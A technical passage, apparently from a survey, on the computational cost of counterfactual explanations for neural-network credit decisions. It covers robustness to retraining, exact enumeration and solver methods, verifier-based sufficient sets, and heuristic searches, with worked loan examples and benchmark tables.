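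In symbols, the problem is to minimise cost(a) subject to f(x after action a) = approve. The cost covers only what the person does, since the side effects take no further effort. In the loan network, if getting a job also led to savings, B would need to make only two changes on this route, getting a job and finding a guarantor, instead of three. Side effects can also do harm, as in the earlier example of changing employer.

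The answer is reliable only if the equations are accurate. If people save only £100 of each extra £1,000, the raise to 36 brings her savings to 5.6 and her score to 58.4, and the lender refuses her again. The ordinary counterfactual ignores side effects, so it overstates the raise she needs in this example, but it would understate it if the side effects were harmful.

Artelt and colleagues call the lack of complexity results for causal counterfactuals alarming, because people use counterfactuals in settings where causes matter. The causal problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, because it includes the ordinary problem, which is already NP-hard, as the special case in which no feature affects another. If the causal equations are known and quick to solve, the bank can still check a proposed action with little computation, by working out the side effects and running the network once. It is not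 yet known whether finding counterfactuals for linear models stays easy when changes have side effects.

### Surviving a retrained model

To make its advice last through retraining, the bank can require the change to work for every network in a set Δ of possible successors:

f′(y) = approve for every network f′ in Δ

The loan network shows how easily a minimum change can fail. With a job and a clean record, B has p = 1 and q = 0, so the final sum p + q − 1 is exactly 0, just enough for approval. If retraining changed the constant from −1 to −1.01, the network would refuse B. A job, savings and a guarantor also give exactly 0. Only a file with all four features gives p = 1, q = 1 and a sum of 1. That file would still be approved if every weight and constant in the network's formulas moved by up to 0.05, but B would need four changes instead of two.

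Numeric features generally have the same problem. If a change takes an applicant past the approval threshold, a slightly smaller change would also have been enough, so the smallest change always leaves the applicant right at the threshold.

How much computation it takes to check the condition depends on how the bank describes Δ. If Δ is a list of 20 networks, checking a change takes 20 runs. If Δ contains every network whose weights differ from the present ones by at most a given amount, there are infinitely many networks to check. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether some network in such a range would reverse the decision on a given counterfactual is NP-complete. The proof encodes a 3-SAT problem in the network, so that choosing weights within their ranges corresponds to choosing which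 variables are true.

Checking a proposed change takes little computation under the other conditions, but it is hard when the change must remain valid for every network in Δ. Searching for the smallest change means finding a y that meets this requirement, which has the form of a Σ2p problem, although the survey by Artelt and colleagues lists it only as NP-hard.

Linear models are again an exception. Suppose retraining can move each weight and the threshold of the earlier model, which had weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, by up to 0.5. In the worst case for an applicant, the weights fall to 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 and the threshold rises to 6.5. The bank can sort the features by these lower weights. An applicant who has only the last feature still needs two changes, but the only pair certain to be enough is the first and second features. Under the original model, the first and third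 or the second and third would also have worked.

For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues replace proof with sampling. They draw n networks at random from the range and run each on the counterfactual. If fewer than a fraction R of the networks in the range approve it, the chance that all n do so is less than Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 1,378, this bound is about 0.1%. If all 1,378 approve, the bank can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the networks in the range would. The test takes under two seconds at a thousand runs a second and requires no retraining.

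### How often counterfactuals fail after retraining

Marzari and colleagues also measured what happens after real retraining. They trained a network on half of a dataset, generated 50 counterfactuals with each method, then trained another network on all the data. ROAR, an earlier method that its designers built to withstand model changes, did badly on two of the four datasets:

| Dataset | ROAR, original network | ROAR, retrained network | Sampling method, original network | Sampling method, retrained network |
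|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 82% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Air pollution | 88% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-business loans | 82% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit | 62% | 60% | 100% | 94% |

Each figure is the share of counterfactuals that received the wanted decision, so 94% means that three of the 50 failed. A method that requires every network in the range to give the wanted decision had no failures on any dataset, but on the diabetes data its changes were nearly three times as large as those from the sampling method.

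On the credit data, the counterfactuals remained valid after retraining even though the guarantees didn't cover the retrained network. The methods allowed for weight changes of up to 0.05, but retraining changed some weights by as much as 1.28. Two networks can have very different weights and still make similar decisions, so a limit on weight changes is a poor description of what retraining does.

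*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) instead defines the possible successors by how the bank might produce them, for example with a different random starting point or slightly different training data. A counterfactual is δ-robust if a network drawn at random from these successors gives it the same decision as the original network does, with probability at least δ.

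Testing this directly requires training real networks, but the bank can use the same ones for many applicants. By the formula above, if 59 independently retrained networks all approve a change, the bank can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such networks would. Each applicant then requires 59 extra runs. The calculation holds only if the bank chooses the change before testing it. If the bank keeps trying new changes on the same 59 networks until one passes, that change may have passed by chance.

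*Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) shifts computation to training by training the model and a counterfactual generator together, which avoids solving a demanding optimisation problem for every explanation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 method that returns a region of counterfactuals instead of a single point. The bank could then give the applicant a range of incomes that all lead to approval, which could help with the earlier worry that a bigger raise than the bank suggested might still end in refusal.

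None of these methods can protect an applicant if the bank tightens its lending policy or a recession changes who repays. A bank that wants to promise her a result could instead agree to use its current network to judge her if she reapplies within, say, six months. It would need to keep that network and run it once when she returns, and it would risk lending based on an outdated model.

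## Exact answers by enumeration and solvers

If the bank can run its network on every candidate change, it can apply conditions such as plausibility or fixed features by discarding the candidates that break them. There are usually far too many candidates to try them all, but applicants mostly want short explanations, and the bank can often try every change that involves only a few features.

### Trying every change up to a given size

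Suppose there are n features with D possible values each. To change exactly j of them, the bank picks the j features, which it can do in C(n, j) ways, and gives each one of its D − 1 other values. Trying every change of up to k features therefore takes this many model evaluations:

C(n, 1)·(D − 1) + C(n, 2)·(D − 1)² + … + C(n, k)·(D − 1)^k

B has five yes/no features. Five runs of the network, one for each single change, show that no single change is enough for approval. Ten more runs cover all the pairs, and only giving B both a job and a clean record brings approval. Fifteen runs are therefore enough to find B's minimum change and prove that no other change is as small.

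With 30 features of ten values each, and a million evaluations a second, the costs are:

| Features changed | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| one | 270 | under a millisecond |
| up to two | 35,505 | 0.04 seconds |
| up to three | 3.0 million | 3 seconds |
| up to four | 183 million | 3 minutes |
| up to five | 8.6 billion | 2.4 hours |
| up to six | 324 billion | nearly 4 days |

The assumed speed is modest for a small network. With 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, one evaluation takes about a thousand multiplications, and an ordinary processor can do a billion multiplications a second if it handles applicants in large batches. At a thousand evaluations a second, trying up to three changes would take 50 minutes, and trying up to four would take two days.

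This is consistent with the proof that the minimum-change query is NP-complete, because that proof concerns a k that can grow with the number of features, n. For a fixed k, the number of evaluations grows roughly as n to the power k, which is polynomial. A bank with a few dozen features and a fast model can therefore give exact answers whenever the smallest change involves three or four of them.

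If no change of up to three features works, the bank still knows that the minimum is at least four. If a quick search that doesn't guarantee the smallest change has already found one of four features, three seconds of enumeration will prove that no smaller change exists.

The same runs also show which features were necessary, because the first row of the table is the one-feature test applied to every feature. Each contrastive set found proves that its features were relevant, but a feature that appears in none of them might still belong to a larger set.

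Conditions usually make enumeration faster. If ten of the 30 features are fixed, trying up to five changes takes 948 million runs instead of 8.6 billion, or 16 minutes instead of 2.4 hours. A plausibility check adds little time, since the bank needs to apply it only to candidates that the network approves.

If some changes are much harder for the applicant than others, the easiest route may involve changing more than three features, and a search limited to three would miss it.

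Enumeration also quickly becomes impractical for images. A small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels. Changing one pixel gives about 200,000 candidates. Changing up to two gives 20 billion, which would take five and a half hours to check at about a million per second, and changing up to three would take over 40 years. For a feature that can take any value in a range, such as income, the values must first be rounded, and enumeration is exact only for the rounded values.

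### Writing a network as inequalities

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them or proves that there are none. It can rule out large groups of candidates at once and handle numeric features without rounding.

A mixed-integer linear solver, one common kind, accepts linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, but the ReLU function bends at zero, so each hidden unit needs a yes/no variable that records which side of the bend its input is on.

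Let h = relu(z), and suppose that z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The solver receives a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ U·a
- h ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases, h = relu(z).

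In the loan network, p = relu(x1 + x2 − 1) is positive only for an applicant with a job and a clean record. The sum inside the brackets lies between −1 and 1, so L = −1 and U = 1, and the inequalities become:

- p ≥ 0
- p ≥ x1 + x2 − 1
- p ≤ a
- p ≤ x1 + x2 − a

If x1 and x2 are both 1, the second inequality requires p to be at least 1, so a must be 1 and p is 1. If both are 0, setting a to 1 would require p to be −1 or less, which the first inequality forbids. The solver must therefore set a to 0, which makes p equal to 0.

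The other two units, c and q, each get four inequalities in the same way. The wanted decision adds one more, p + q − 1 ≥ 0. The distance to minimise is the number of changed features. All of B's features are 0, so B's distance is x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5. A has a job and a guarantor, so A's distance is (1 − x1) + x2 + x3 + (1 − x4) + x5.

For a numeric feature, the size of the change is an absolute value, which also has a bend. The bank can encode it with a variable d and two inequalities, d ≥ x′ − x and d ≥ x − x′. Minimising the distance then makes d equal to the absolute difference. Fixing a feature or restricting the direction in which it can change takes one extra constraint. If the plausibility function π is a ReLU network, the bank can encode its units like those of the lending network.

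Some units need no yes/no variable. If z can never be negative, h equals z, and if z can never be positive, h is 0. Each remaining unit can be on or off, which doubles the number of patterns the solver may have to consider. Twenty such units give about a million patterns, and 40 give about a trillion.

The number of undecided units depends on how far the features may move. If every feature must stay within 1% of its current value, most units may be unable to switch. Many more are undecided if the search allows the applicant's income to double. Timings for tiny changes to images are therefore a poor guide to how long a bank's search will take.

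### How a solver proves that a change is the smallest

A typical solver starts by letting the yes/no variables take fractional values. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. For B, the relaxed problem's solution is to get a job and change nothing else. The on/off variables for p and q are both ½, so p and q can each be ½. Their sum is 1, which counts as an approval.

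B can't get the loan this way, but the solver's result still proves that B needs at least one change. Relaxing the problem only adds possibilities, so the true minimum can't be below the relaxed one.

It then splits the problem in two according to whether p is off or on:

| Case | Relaxed minimum | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| p is off | 3 | B needs a job, savings and a guarantor |
| p is on | 1.5 | at least two changes, as changes come in whole numbers |

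In the second case, the relaxed solution is a job and half a clean record. Rounding the half up to a whole gives a real change of size two, which the network approves. No change in the first case is smaller than three, so two is the proven minimum. On larger problems this method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting and drops every branch whose lower bound is no better than the best change found so far.

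In the worst case, the number of branches still grows exponentially. But a solver that runs out of time can usually return the best change it has found and a lower bound, which is the smallest bound among the open branches. Suppose a quick search has already suggested a job, savings and a guarantor. If the bank stops the solver before the split, it knows that three changes are enough and at least one is needed. After the split, it knows that at least two are needed.

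The distance between the two numbers is the optimality gap. If a solver has found a change that alters six features and its lower bound is 3.2, the minimum is at least four. The bank can tell the applicant that these six changes would have been enough, that no three changes would have been, and that it doesn't know whether four or five could have been.

A solver may time out before it finds any change that works. The bank can avoid this by starting the solver with the values of an approved past applicant who meets the same conditions, which gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest change.

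Solvers also use rounded arithmetic and typically accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount. B's minimum change lands exactly on the approval threshold, where such an error could matter. Running the real network once on the proposed change shows whether it works. The lower bound can't be checked as quickly, so the claim that no smaller change works depends on the solver's accuracy.

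### Solvers for the nearest counterfactual

The bank can also set a limit on the distance and ask only whether a counterfactual exists within it. Karimi and colleagues built their MACE system on this idea (*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, 2019). MACE translates the model, the distance and any plausibility conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles logic and arithmetic together.

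The search halves the range of possible limits after each answer, closing in on the minimum. If distances run from 0 to 1, ten questions narrow it to within a thousandth. Every "yes" comes with a counterfactual and every "no" raises the lower bound, so this search can also stop early and report the gap between the closest counterfactual's distance and that bound.

MACE found a counterfactual for every person in its tests, and these were significantly closer to the original cases than those from earlier methods. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), MACE accepts any number of conditions and a family of distance measures that includes the sum of absolute differences and straight-line distance.

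A neural network can be translated into logic, but solving the resulting formula can be slow. Mohammadi and others (2021) therefore used mixed-integer programming to find the nearest counterfactuals. On three datasets about income, reoffending and credit, they reported running times comparable to gradient search while keeping the guarantee on distance. The data tables and networks were small, as they are at many lenders, so the results don't establish how the method would perform on networks with thousands of hidden units.

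### Verifiers and the search for sufficient sets

Much of the recent progress has come from neural-network verifiers, which are programs used to prove that a network's decision stays the same throughout a region of inputs, for example when every pixel of an image may change slightly. If some input in the region gets a different decision, an exact verifier returns that input, which is a counterfactual. Calling the verifier on smaller and larger regions would therefore find the nearest counterfactual.

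Most tools that use verifiers to produce explanations look for sufficient sets instead. They start with all features fixed and try to free them one at a time, calling the verifier at each step. For an image with 784 pixels, this can take 784 hard queries.

Unlike a counterfactual, a sufficient set does not identify a change that would get the applicant approved. For B, {2,4} means that the missing record and the missing guarantor guaranteed a refusal, but B would still be refused after supplying both. Running times for sufficient sets are therefore evidence about how large a network verifiers can handle, but only indirect evidence about how long counterfactuals take to compute.

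In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of hard queries. They compared their method with VERIX+, which they consider the best earlier tool. VERIX+ uses the exact verifier Marabou and tests features in batches. If freeing a whole batch is safe, one query is enough. If not, VERIX+ splits the batch in half.

Features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together, as with B's job and payment record. FAME handles this by enclosing the network's output between straight-line bounds, an approximation that takes little compute and is similar to the relaxed problem above. The bounds give a maximum for how far each feature could push the output towards another decision. FAME frees features together as long as these maximums add up to too little to change the decision. It then recalculates the bounds with those features freed and tries to free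 more.

Any set that the approximation identifies as sufficient is sufficient, but the approximation can fail to identify some sufficient sets.

The main tests used networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs, on a laptop-class processor. Each entry gives the average size of the sufficient set and the average time to find it:

| Network | Inputs | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
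|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 3,072 | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 3,072 | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by up to 25 times. The paper also claims consistently smaller explanations, but FAME's explanations for the fully connected sign network were larger than those from VERIX+. On that network, a single round of FAME left an average of 243 features in the explanation, while repeated rounds left 333, even though further rounds should only free more features. The two averages may cover different images.

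The networks have many inputs but are small, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each. The guarantee is also narrower than the earlier definition of a sufficient set, because it only covers images in which each free pixel changes by at most 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for signs. In a credit model, a similar guarantee would cover a slightly wrong income, but not one twice as high.

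FAME has its own version of an optimality gap. After freeing as many features as it can, it uses fast attacks to look for features that have to stay. A feature has to stay if changing it along with those already free alters the decision. The gap consists of the features that are neither freed nor shown to be necessary, which a stronger verifier might still free.

This limit was very cautious. For the convolutional digit network, it allowed for 104 unnecessary features on average, but VERIX+ then removed only about nine. For the convolutional sign network, it allowed for 220, and VERIX+ ran for another 131 seconds per image without removing any. A large gap can therefore result from a weak proof, even when the answer is already good.

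The exact method, VERIX+ with Marabou, consistently ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, a deeper network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. ResNet-2B classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. FAME finished on every image it processed, but its main stage took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

That stage freed 476 pixels on average. Boumazouza and colleagues report that the complete procedure freed fewer, 241 on average, which leaves about three-quarters of the picture in the explanation. They say the explanations are larger than a minimal set mainly because the bounds are loose, and the bounds get looser as networks get deeper. A person would learn little from such a large explanation, even though it comes with a proof.

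### One language for many explanation queries

So far, each question has needed its own program. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single language, ExplAIner, in which a user can write many different questions about a model with yes/no features and a yes/no decision. A general procedure answers them with a SAT solver, which determines whether a logical formula in yes/no variables can be true.

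The language describes cases in which some features may be left open, such as the partial case "no job, everything else open". The language has two tests that refer to the model. AllPos holds if the model approves every way of filling in the open features, and AllNeg holds if it refuses every one. AllNeg holds for "no job, everything else open" in the loan network, so the missing job is a sufficient set for B's refusal.

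Two further relations compare partial cases. One holds if the second case keeps everything the first specifies, and the other holds if the second case specifies at least as many features as the first. With these relations, users can ask for minimal or smallest sufficient sets, contrastive sets, minimum changes, and necessary or relevant features.

Suppose B wants to check whether {1}, the missing job, is a smallest sufficient set. The procedure first tests whether {1} is sufficient, then uses the SAT solver to check whether any smaller set is too. If none is, {1} is a smallest sufficient set. The number of solver calls depends on the question, not on the model's size. An earlier language, FOIL, had no such limit. It let users chain phrases such as "there is a case such that for every case there is another", and some of its questions were too hard for this approach even on decision trees.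 ExplAIner restricts how users can combine these phrases.

The fixed number of solver calls applies to checking a proposed answer. Finding one takes more calls, and ExplAIner can express some questions for which even a polynomial number of calls is probably not enough. Arenas and colleagues therefore define a smaller language for finding answers, Opt-FOIL, which still covers sufficient sets and minimum changes. Its procedure finds any valid answer, searches for a better one, and repeats until none exists. Building each answer takes at most two calls per feature. Finding a minimum change among 30 yes/no features takes at most about 30 rounds of 60 calls each.

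Users can also combine conditions. If B receives {2,4} as an explanation, B can ask for another minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain it. The answer will be {1} or {2,3}. B can then exclude both known sets to get the last one.

These guarantees hold for models on which AllPos and AllNeg can be evaluated in polynomial time, such as decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit. Even then, the result limits only the number of calls, and a single call can take exponential time in the worst case.

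General neural networks don't meet the condition. Evaluating AllNeg on a partial case means checking whether a set of features is sufficient, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Finding a smaller sufficient set requires guessing a set and proving that no combination of values for the open features leads to approval. One SAT call can handle the guess, but no known encoding includes the proof in the same call without making the formula exponentially large. Translating the network into a suitable circuit first doesn't help, because the circuit may be exponentially larger than the network.

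The minimum change is an exception because its definition applies the two tests only to complete applications, and the network can evaluate each of those in one run. If someone claims that a job and a clean record are B's minimum change, one run shows whether those changes bring approval, and one SAT call then checks whether the network approves any application closer to B's. This works for any ReLU network with yes/no features, if the solver can finish the call.

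## Approximate answers by search and generation

Instead of a solver, a bank can use a heuristic, a method that looks for a good change without proving that it is the smallest. A counterfactual is valid if it receives the wanted decision, which the bank can check with one model evaluation. It is harder to check how much smaller or more realistic the change could have been.

### Starting from a recorded case

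The heuristic that needs the least computation searches the bank's records. If the bank has stored the network's decision on each past applicant, it can find the approved applicant most similar to a new one without running the network. Comparing one application with 100,000 past applications with 30 features each takes about three million subtractions, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

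Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, measure the difference between two cases feature by feature. A difference in category counts as 1, and a numeric difference counts as a fraction of the feature's range. They use only recorded cases that the model classified correctly, which for a lender would mean approved applicants who went on to repay.

Suppose the closest approved applicant to B is (1,1,1,1,0), who has a job, a clean record, savings and a guarantor. As in the earlier example, the bank undoes the differences one at a time and restores any that the approval needs. If it starts with the guarantor, B is left with two changes, a job and a clean record. If it starts with the record, the approval depends on both the savings and the guarantor, so B is left with three changes. This happens only when the bank tries the record before both the savings and the guarantor, as it does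 in eight of the 24 possible orders. Trying five random orders takes 20 runs, and the chance that all five miss the two-change answer is less than one in 200. In a larger network, good orders may be much rarer, so repeating the search improves the odds of finding a short answer but doesn't guarantee one.

NICE works in the opposite direction, starting with B's own file and copying in the approved applicant's values one by one. Each time, it chooses the value that improves the model's score most, and it stops when the decision changes. It always finds an answer, because in the worst case it copies the whole approved file. If the files differ in 30 values, this takes at most 465 runs of the model.

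On the loan network, B's score stays at −1 whichever single value NICE copies first, so the score gives it no basis for choosing. If NICE happens to copy the guarantor, then the record, then the job, B receives a list of three changes, although the guarantor is unnecessary. Testing afterwards whether each change can be undone, one at a time, would remove the guarantor from the list.

The copied values can also be larger than necessary. If the approved applicant has £22,000 in savings and B's counterpart at another bank has £10,000, the answer will be £22,000 even if £15,000 would be enough. The bank can test the midpoint and keep halving the interval in which the decision changes. Ten runs narrow a £12,000 difference to about £12.

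Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a similar search, but replace an applicant's values with the average or most common value in the data. If most applicants have no guarantor, the search never tries giving B one, so it may find no answer. NICE avoids this problem, but a mixture of two real files may not be realistic. In tests on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible counterfactuals tended to require more or larger changes.

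### Following the slope of the score

Gradient descent needs no recorded cases, but it does need a model whose score changes smoothly and access to its slopes. Suppose a lender uses income x1 and savings x2, both in tens of thousands of pounds:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = x1 + 2·x2 − 5

The lender approves at a score of 0.5, which means z = 0. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and savings of £10,000 has z = −1 and a score of 0.27. Following Wachter and colleagues, the search minimises a prediction error plus a distance:

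10·(score − 1)² + (x1′ − 2)² + (x2′ − 1)²

At the start, the distance is zero and has no slope. The prediction error has a slope of −2.87 for income and −5.75 for savings, which is twice as steep because savings have twice the weight. The search multiplies each slope by a step size of 0.05 and moves the feature by that amount in the opposite direction. This raises income by 0.144 and savings by 0.287, to about £21,400 and £12,900, and the score rises to 0.43. On the second step, the distance terms make the increases slightly smaller, but the score still reaches 0.59, an approval.

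If the search continues until the two pulls balance, it settles at an income of £24,300 and savings of £18,600, with a score of 0.76. An income of £22,000 and savings of £14,000 would have been enough. The search overshoots because the squared error keeps falling as the score approaches 1. If the error is weighted by 1 instead of 10, the search settles at a score of 0.43, which is still a refusal. Many later methods use a hinge loss, which is zero once the score passes the threshold by a chosen margin.

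The search also changes both features, although savings of £15,000 would have been enough with the same income. Gradient descent rarely leaves a feature exactly unchanged, so its answers tend to be long lists of small changes.

Yes/no features cause a different problem, because the search may suggest 0.4 of a guarantor, and rounding this to 0 or 1 can undo the approval. The search can't start at all for B, because all three hidden units of the loan network are off, each with an input of −1. A tiny change to any feature therefore has no effect on the output, so every slope is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

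### Keeping some features exactly as they are

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) look for changes that only add to the input. They take the idea from medicine, where a doctor diagnoses flu from a cough, a cold and a fever, but also from the absence of chills and sputum, which would suggest pneumonia. They call such absences pertinent negatives. In one image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, because adding it would make the network read the digit as a 5.

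Their contrastive explanations method takes an input and the network's score for each class. With δ for the additions, it minimises:

c·(lead of the present class) + β·Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ·(rebuilding error)

The first term stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. The last term is optional and uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them. If the autoencoder rebuilds an input badly, that input is probably unlike the training data.

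The β term can keep a feature unchanged. After each gradient step, the algorithm shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. In the lender example, adding 3·Σ|δ| to the objective shrinks each change by 0.15 per step. The first gradient step raises income by 0.144 and savings by 0.287, and the shrinkage reduces these changes to zero and 0.137. Income stays at its original value from then on, and the search settles at savings of £16,300 with a score of 0.57.

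The method can't recommend that an applicant pay off an existing debt, because it only considers additions. It can also shrink the changes until none are left. When Markou and colleagues ran it on the Folktables census data, 55% of its counterfactuals were valid and the average number of changed features was 0.55, so at least 45% of the outputs changed nothing. Their figures for the same method on another census dataset, 87% valid with an average of 0.51 changes, are hard to reconcile, because a valid counterfactual has to change at least one feature.

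### Searching with many candidates

Evolutionary search needs only the model's outputs. It starts with a population of altered applications, runs the model on each, keeps the best and makes new ones by combining those or changing their values at random. Artelt and colleagues note that this is the most popular approach for categorical features and is also common for tree-based models, which have no useful slopes.

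For B, mixing two failed files can produce a successful one. The network refuses B with only a job or only a clean record, but approves B with both. However, both parent files score −1, so the search does not favor them over other failures and may discard them before combining them.

An evolutionary search with a population of 100 over 50 generations takes 5,000 model evaluations. With 30 yes/no features, trying every change of up to three features takes only 4,525 and proves which successful change is smallest. Evolutionary search is therefore mainly useful when features have many values or when the answer may involve many features.

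DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, looks for several different counterfactuals at once. Its objective rewards valid and close answers, and adds a bonus for diversity. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the bonus is proportional to:

1 − 1/(1 + d)²

This value is zero if the two answers are identical. B's two routes (job and record, or job, savings and guarantor) differ in three features, so d = 3 and the value is 0.94. B would then learn of both routes and could choose the easier one, but the bonus may push some answers further from B's file than necessary. DiCE's original version uses gradient descent, and the software also offers random and genetic searches. A final pass restores numeric features to their original values where the approval doesn't depend on the change.

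### Paying in advance by training a generator

All the methods so far search again for each applicant. A generator moves most of the work into training. It is a second network that takes a refused application and outputs an altered one. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, train one in three stages:

- They pair each refused case with its ten nearest approved cases, and a network F learns to move from one to the other.
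- A second network learns a gate for each feature, which decides whether the change to that feature should go ahead.
- F trains again with the gates fixed, to make the remaining changes smaller.

When an applicant asks for an explanation, the program rounds each gate g to 0 or 1 and computes:

x′ = (1 − g)·x + g·F(x)

A gate of 0 leaves a feature unchanged, so the bank can keep a feature fixed by setting its gate to 0. Training and explaining 1,000 cases took less than 35 seconds in total per dataset on one graphics card.

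The generator never runs the lending model when it answers. It learns from the model's past decisions and from a substitute network that imitates them, so some of its answers fail. These are the results for 1,000 people whom a model predicted would default on credit-card payments, with all columns after the first covering valid counterfactuals only:

| Method | Valid | Numeric features changed, of 14 | Categories changed, of 9 | Average numeric distance |
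|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Wachter) | 96.1% | 14.0 | – | 1.654 |
| DiCE | 100% | 12.6 | 1.6 | 0.111 |
| REVISE | 22.1% | 14.0 | 2.0 | 0.226 |
| DiCoFlex | 100% | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.582 |
| FlowCF | 84.1% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.050 |

REVISE searches for counterfactuals by following gradients through an autoencoder's latent space, while DiCoFlex generates up to 100 candidates and selects valid ones. FlowCF changes far fewer features than either, but some of its counterfactuals fail to change the model's decision. Across six datasets, between 84.1% and 99.7% were valid.

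Panagiotou and Ntoutsi emphasise that FlowCF changed the fewest numeric features on every dataset. The ranking can differ when categorical features are also counted. On the Adult income data, FlowCF changed about 4.9 of 12 features on average and DiCE about 3.2, although DiCE's numeric changes were far larger.

Generators can also change features that don't affect the decision. If approved applicants mostly live in other postcodes, a generator may move B to one of them, even though the loan network ignores postcodes. In an example from the same paper, one method edited photographs of celebrities to change a classifier's output from woman to man, and it also turned blonde hair black because few men in the data are blonde.

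A bank can correct much of this with a few runs of the model. One run shows whether the answer is valid, and if it isn't, the bank can use the nearest approved applicant instead. The bank can then undo the changes one at a time to remove the unnecessary ones, which takes five more runs for an answer that changes five features.

### How often heuristics succeed and how long they take

Comparisons of counterfactual methods can mislead whether they include or exclude invalid counterfactuals. In *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), DiCE appeared to stay closer to the original cases than the paper's own method, but only a third of its counterfactuals were valid. The invalid ones had barely changed the original cases, which improved DiCE's average. Excluding invalid counterfactuals can mislead because the remaining cases may be the easy ones.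 *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) describes a method for heartbeat recordings that scored well on closeness among its valid counterfactuals, although 83% of its counterfactuals were invalid.

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by counting every invalid or missing answer as a failure. It compares its own method with nine earlier heuristics on data about home-equity loans, consumer credit, income and reoffending. The models were ReLU networks with 2 to 32 layers. Each of the 9,000 test cases had a 60-second limit.

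DASH first tries changing single features. It then measures the local slopes at the most promising results and jumps from each to the point where a straight line predicts that the score will cross the threshold. The prediction is exact if no hidden unit switches on or off between the two points. DASH also tries the same slopes from the applicant's original file, in case this gives a smaller change. It keeps up to 16 unsuccessful files for the next round, runs for at most ten rounds, and finally shrinks the best answer by repeated halving. Every file it tries respects the fixed features and allowed directions.

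In 94.6% of cases, DASH found a valid counterfactual within 5% of the shortest distance that any heuristic achieved. Its median time was 0.06 seconds on an ordinary processor. The next best method overall, PGD-bisect, an adapted image attack, did so in 41.1% of cases, with a median time of 0.3 seconds. It found valid counterfactuals in 93.6% of cases, but they were often further from the original input than necessary. Two other attack methods mostly returned changes that reversed the decision but broke the rules about what an applicant can change.

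Of 60 combinations of dataset, distance measure and network depth, DASH led in 36, tied in three and lost in 21. Its losses included the home-equity data, where the researchers' adapted attacks did better. On a gene-expression dataset with a larger network, PGD-bisect came within 5% of the best distance in every case for two of the three distance measures, while DASH did so in 69% to 87% of cases.

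A broader comparison by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, and no method was best on every measure. Among seven methods for explaining individual decisions, DiCE changed the fewest features, while CADEX, a gradient method, stayed closest to the original. Two methods that model the distribution of the data gave the most plausible answers. Average computation times ranged from 11.7 to 474 seconds. The paper doesn't specify whether these times are for a single explanation, so they are better for ranking methods than for estimating how long one applicant would wait.

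Furman and colleagues also tested methods that prepare advice for many people at once, which would save the bank a search for each applicant. One method, AReS, looks for rules that apply to the whole population, but the changes it recommended worked for only 17% of people in the Adult dataset. Giving subgroups separate advice restored most of the validity.

### How close heuristics come to the minimum

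To measure the distance to the true minimum, Pal and colleagues ran exact solvers on the networks with two, four and eight layers. These account for 5,400 of the cases, and a solver proved the minimum within 60 seconds in 3,448 of them, or 64%. DASH found a valid counterfactual in all 3,448 and came within 1% of the proven minimum in 82.7%. Its results within 5% were:

| Distance measure | Cases with a proven minimum | DASH within 5% of it |
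|---|---|---|
| sum of all changes | 1,071 | 99.0% |
| straight-line distance | 1,022 | 95.9% |
| largest single change | 1,355 | 92.3% |

No fast method can guarantee results this close for every network unless P equals NP. On trained networks of this size, a good heuristic evidently does much better than the worst case. The evidence is weaker for the 36% of cases where the solvers ran out of time, because a case that is hard for a solver may also be hard for DASH.

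None of the three measures counts the changed features, so the results also don't show how close DASH comes to the smallest possible number. A bank that wants to promise a short list of changes would do better to try all the small combinations of features first.

### When the advice changes

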